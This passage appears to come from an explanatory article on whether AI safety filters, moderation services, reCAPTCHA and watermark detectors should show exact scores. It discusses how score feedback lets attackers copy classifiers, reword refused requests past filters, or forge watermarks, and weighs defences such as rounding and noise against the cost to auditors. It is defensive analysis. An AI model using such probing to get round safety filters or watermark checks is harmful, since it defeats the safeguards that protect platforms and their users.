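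As an alternative to rounding everyone's scores, *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise only to the scores given to accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious. In one experiment, noise set so that an image classifier kept 75% of its accuracy reduced the accuracy of copies from about 60% to 50%. Recovering nearly all of the loss took about 16 times as many queries, and repeating a query didn't help if the service always gave the same noisy answer to the same image. The researchers describe the method as a way to make copying harder, not to prevent it.

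This method would be dangerous if the noise affected a safety filter's decisions. At the 75% setting, it changed 43% of the image classifier's labels, and the researchers advise against using it in safety-critical systems. An operator could avoid the problem by adding noise only to the displayed score and basing the decision on the original score.

None of these tests directly measures how well rounding hinders a user who rewords a refused request. Tramèr and colleagues point out that copying a whole classifier is generally harder than finding one input it gets wrong, so a defence that fails against copying may also fail against rewording. People can generally still probe a system that reveals only its decisions, though they usually need more queries.

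### What the operator sees and what outsiders see

Any protection from rounding depends only on what outsiders see. A platform can store a score of 0.8317 and use it to set thresholds and order the review queue, while telling the user only that the message was not sent, which reveals at most one bit of information about the score.

Replacing the fine score with four levels inside the platform wouldn't reduce what the user learns, which is still only whether the message passed. It would, however, leave the platform fewer thresholds to choose from. In the invented example with a 5% limit on false alarms, the platform would catch 31% of harmful messages instead of 64%. The security argument therefore supports rounding the score shown to users, but not the score the platform uses internally.

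Even a coarse display can reveal about as much as a three-decimal score. A refusal that shows a separate yes or no for each of ten categories of harm can carry up to ten bits. That detail also helps honest users understand what went wrong, so a platform has to decide which categories are worth explaining. For example, it might name the rule when it removes an insult but not when it refuses a request about weapons.

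Hiding the score also works only if outsiders can't get it elsewhere. Anyone can download a published guard model and calculate its scores without the platform seeing the queries. A platform that uses such a model can still keep its threshold, any extra training and the sender's history private.

### Customers who may be attackers

Companies that sell filters cannot reliably separate operators from outsiders, because almost anyone can become a customer. Google and OpenAI return numerical scores to customers of their moderation services, and a customer may be trying to get past the same filter on someone else's platform.

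Google's reCAPTCHA, which estimates whether a website's visitors are people or bots, gives new customers coarser scores. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, the service has 11 score levels, from 0.0 for the riskiest visitors to 1.0 for the safest, but new customers see only 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. To get all 11, they must add a billing account, which triggers an automatic security review.

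The guide doesn't explain the restriction, which may be partly commercial. The rounding alone adds little security, because it only reduces the maximum information in each answer from 3.5 bits to 2. The billing account may matter more, since it makes customers easier to identify and new accounts harder to create in bulk.

Honest customers lose precision, since thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same effect on a new website, where no visitor scores between 0.3 and 0.7. They also lose the reasons for a score, which Google withholds until the review. These include a code that means the site has had too little traffic for a reliable analysis. Owners of small new websites are the most likely to need that warning, but they are also the least likely to have a billing account.

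A vendor that suspects only a few customers could degrade scores only for flagged accounts, as in *Caliber*. The detector will flag some honest customers by mistake, and the harm depends on how they use the service. Customers who read only the top label notice a change only when that label flips, but much milder noise affects those who use the full scores. *Caliber* therefore recommends a way to appeal and regular checks on whether the detector treats some groups of customers unfairly.

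### The cost to honest developers and auditors

Hiding scores slows honest testing for the same reason it slows probing. An auditor might want to know whether an update has slightly raised a filter's scores for harmless messages. If the scores are normally distributed and the filter flags 5% of these messages, an auditor who sees only decisions needs about 4.5 times as many messages as one who sees the scores. If the filter flags 1%, the auditor needs about 14 times as many. An attacker with many accounts may be able to send the extra messages more easily than a small research group.

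Watermark detectors show how a lack of scores can affect a public dispute. These detectors look for a statistical pattern that an AI company has built into its models' text. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its new models would watermark all their text. Some users objected that the mark was too easy to remove, and others that nobody could escape it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) argues that to test such claims on the deployed system, outsiders need a detector that reports a confidence score. A score would let a researcher see how much each round of editing weakens the mark, whereas a yes-or-no answer would show only when the text crosses the threshold.

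*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends that a detector show its score, its threshold, the expected false alarm rate and the kind of text used for calibration. Showing the score would make the detector easier to check, but *VOW* (2026) warns that people without the secret key may be able to use exact feedback to construct text that passes as watermarked.

Much of what honest users need doesn't require a score for each text. A provider can publish its threshold and its false alarm rates for different kinds of text without giving outsiders feedback on particular attempts. Auditors do need individual scores, but a provider can give them access under a contract and log their queries. Nemecek and colleagues call for accredited audits and a shared testing protocol, so that the provider doesn't decide alone who may check its claims. A small developer whose harmless messages keep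 getting blocked would still have to rely on the published rates or ask the provider to look up the scores.
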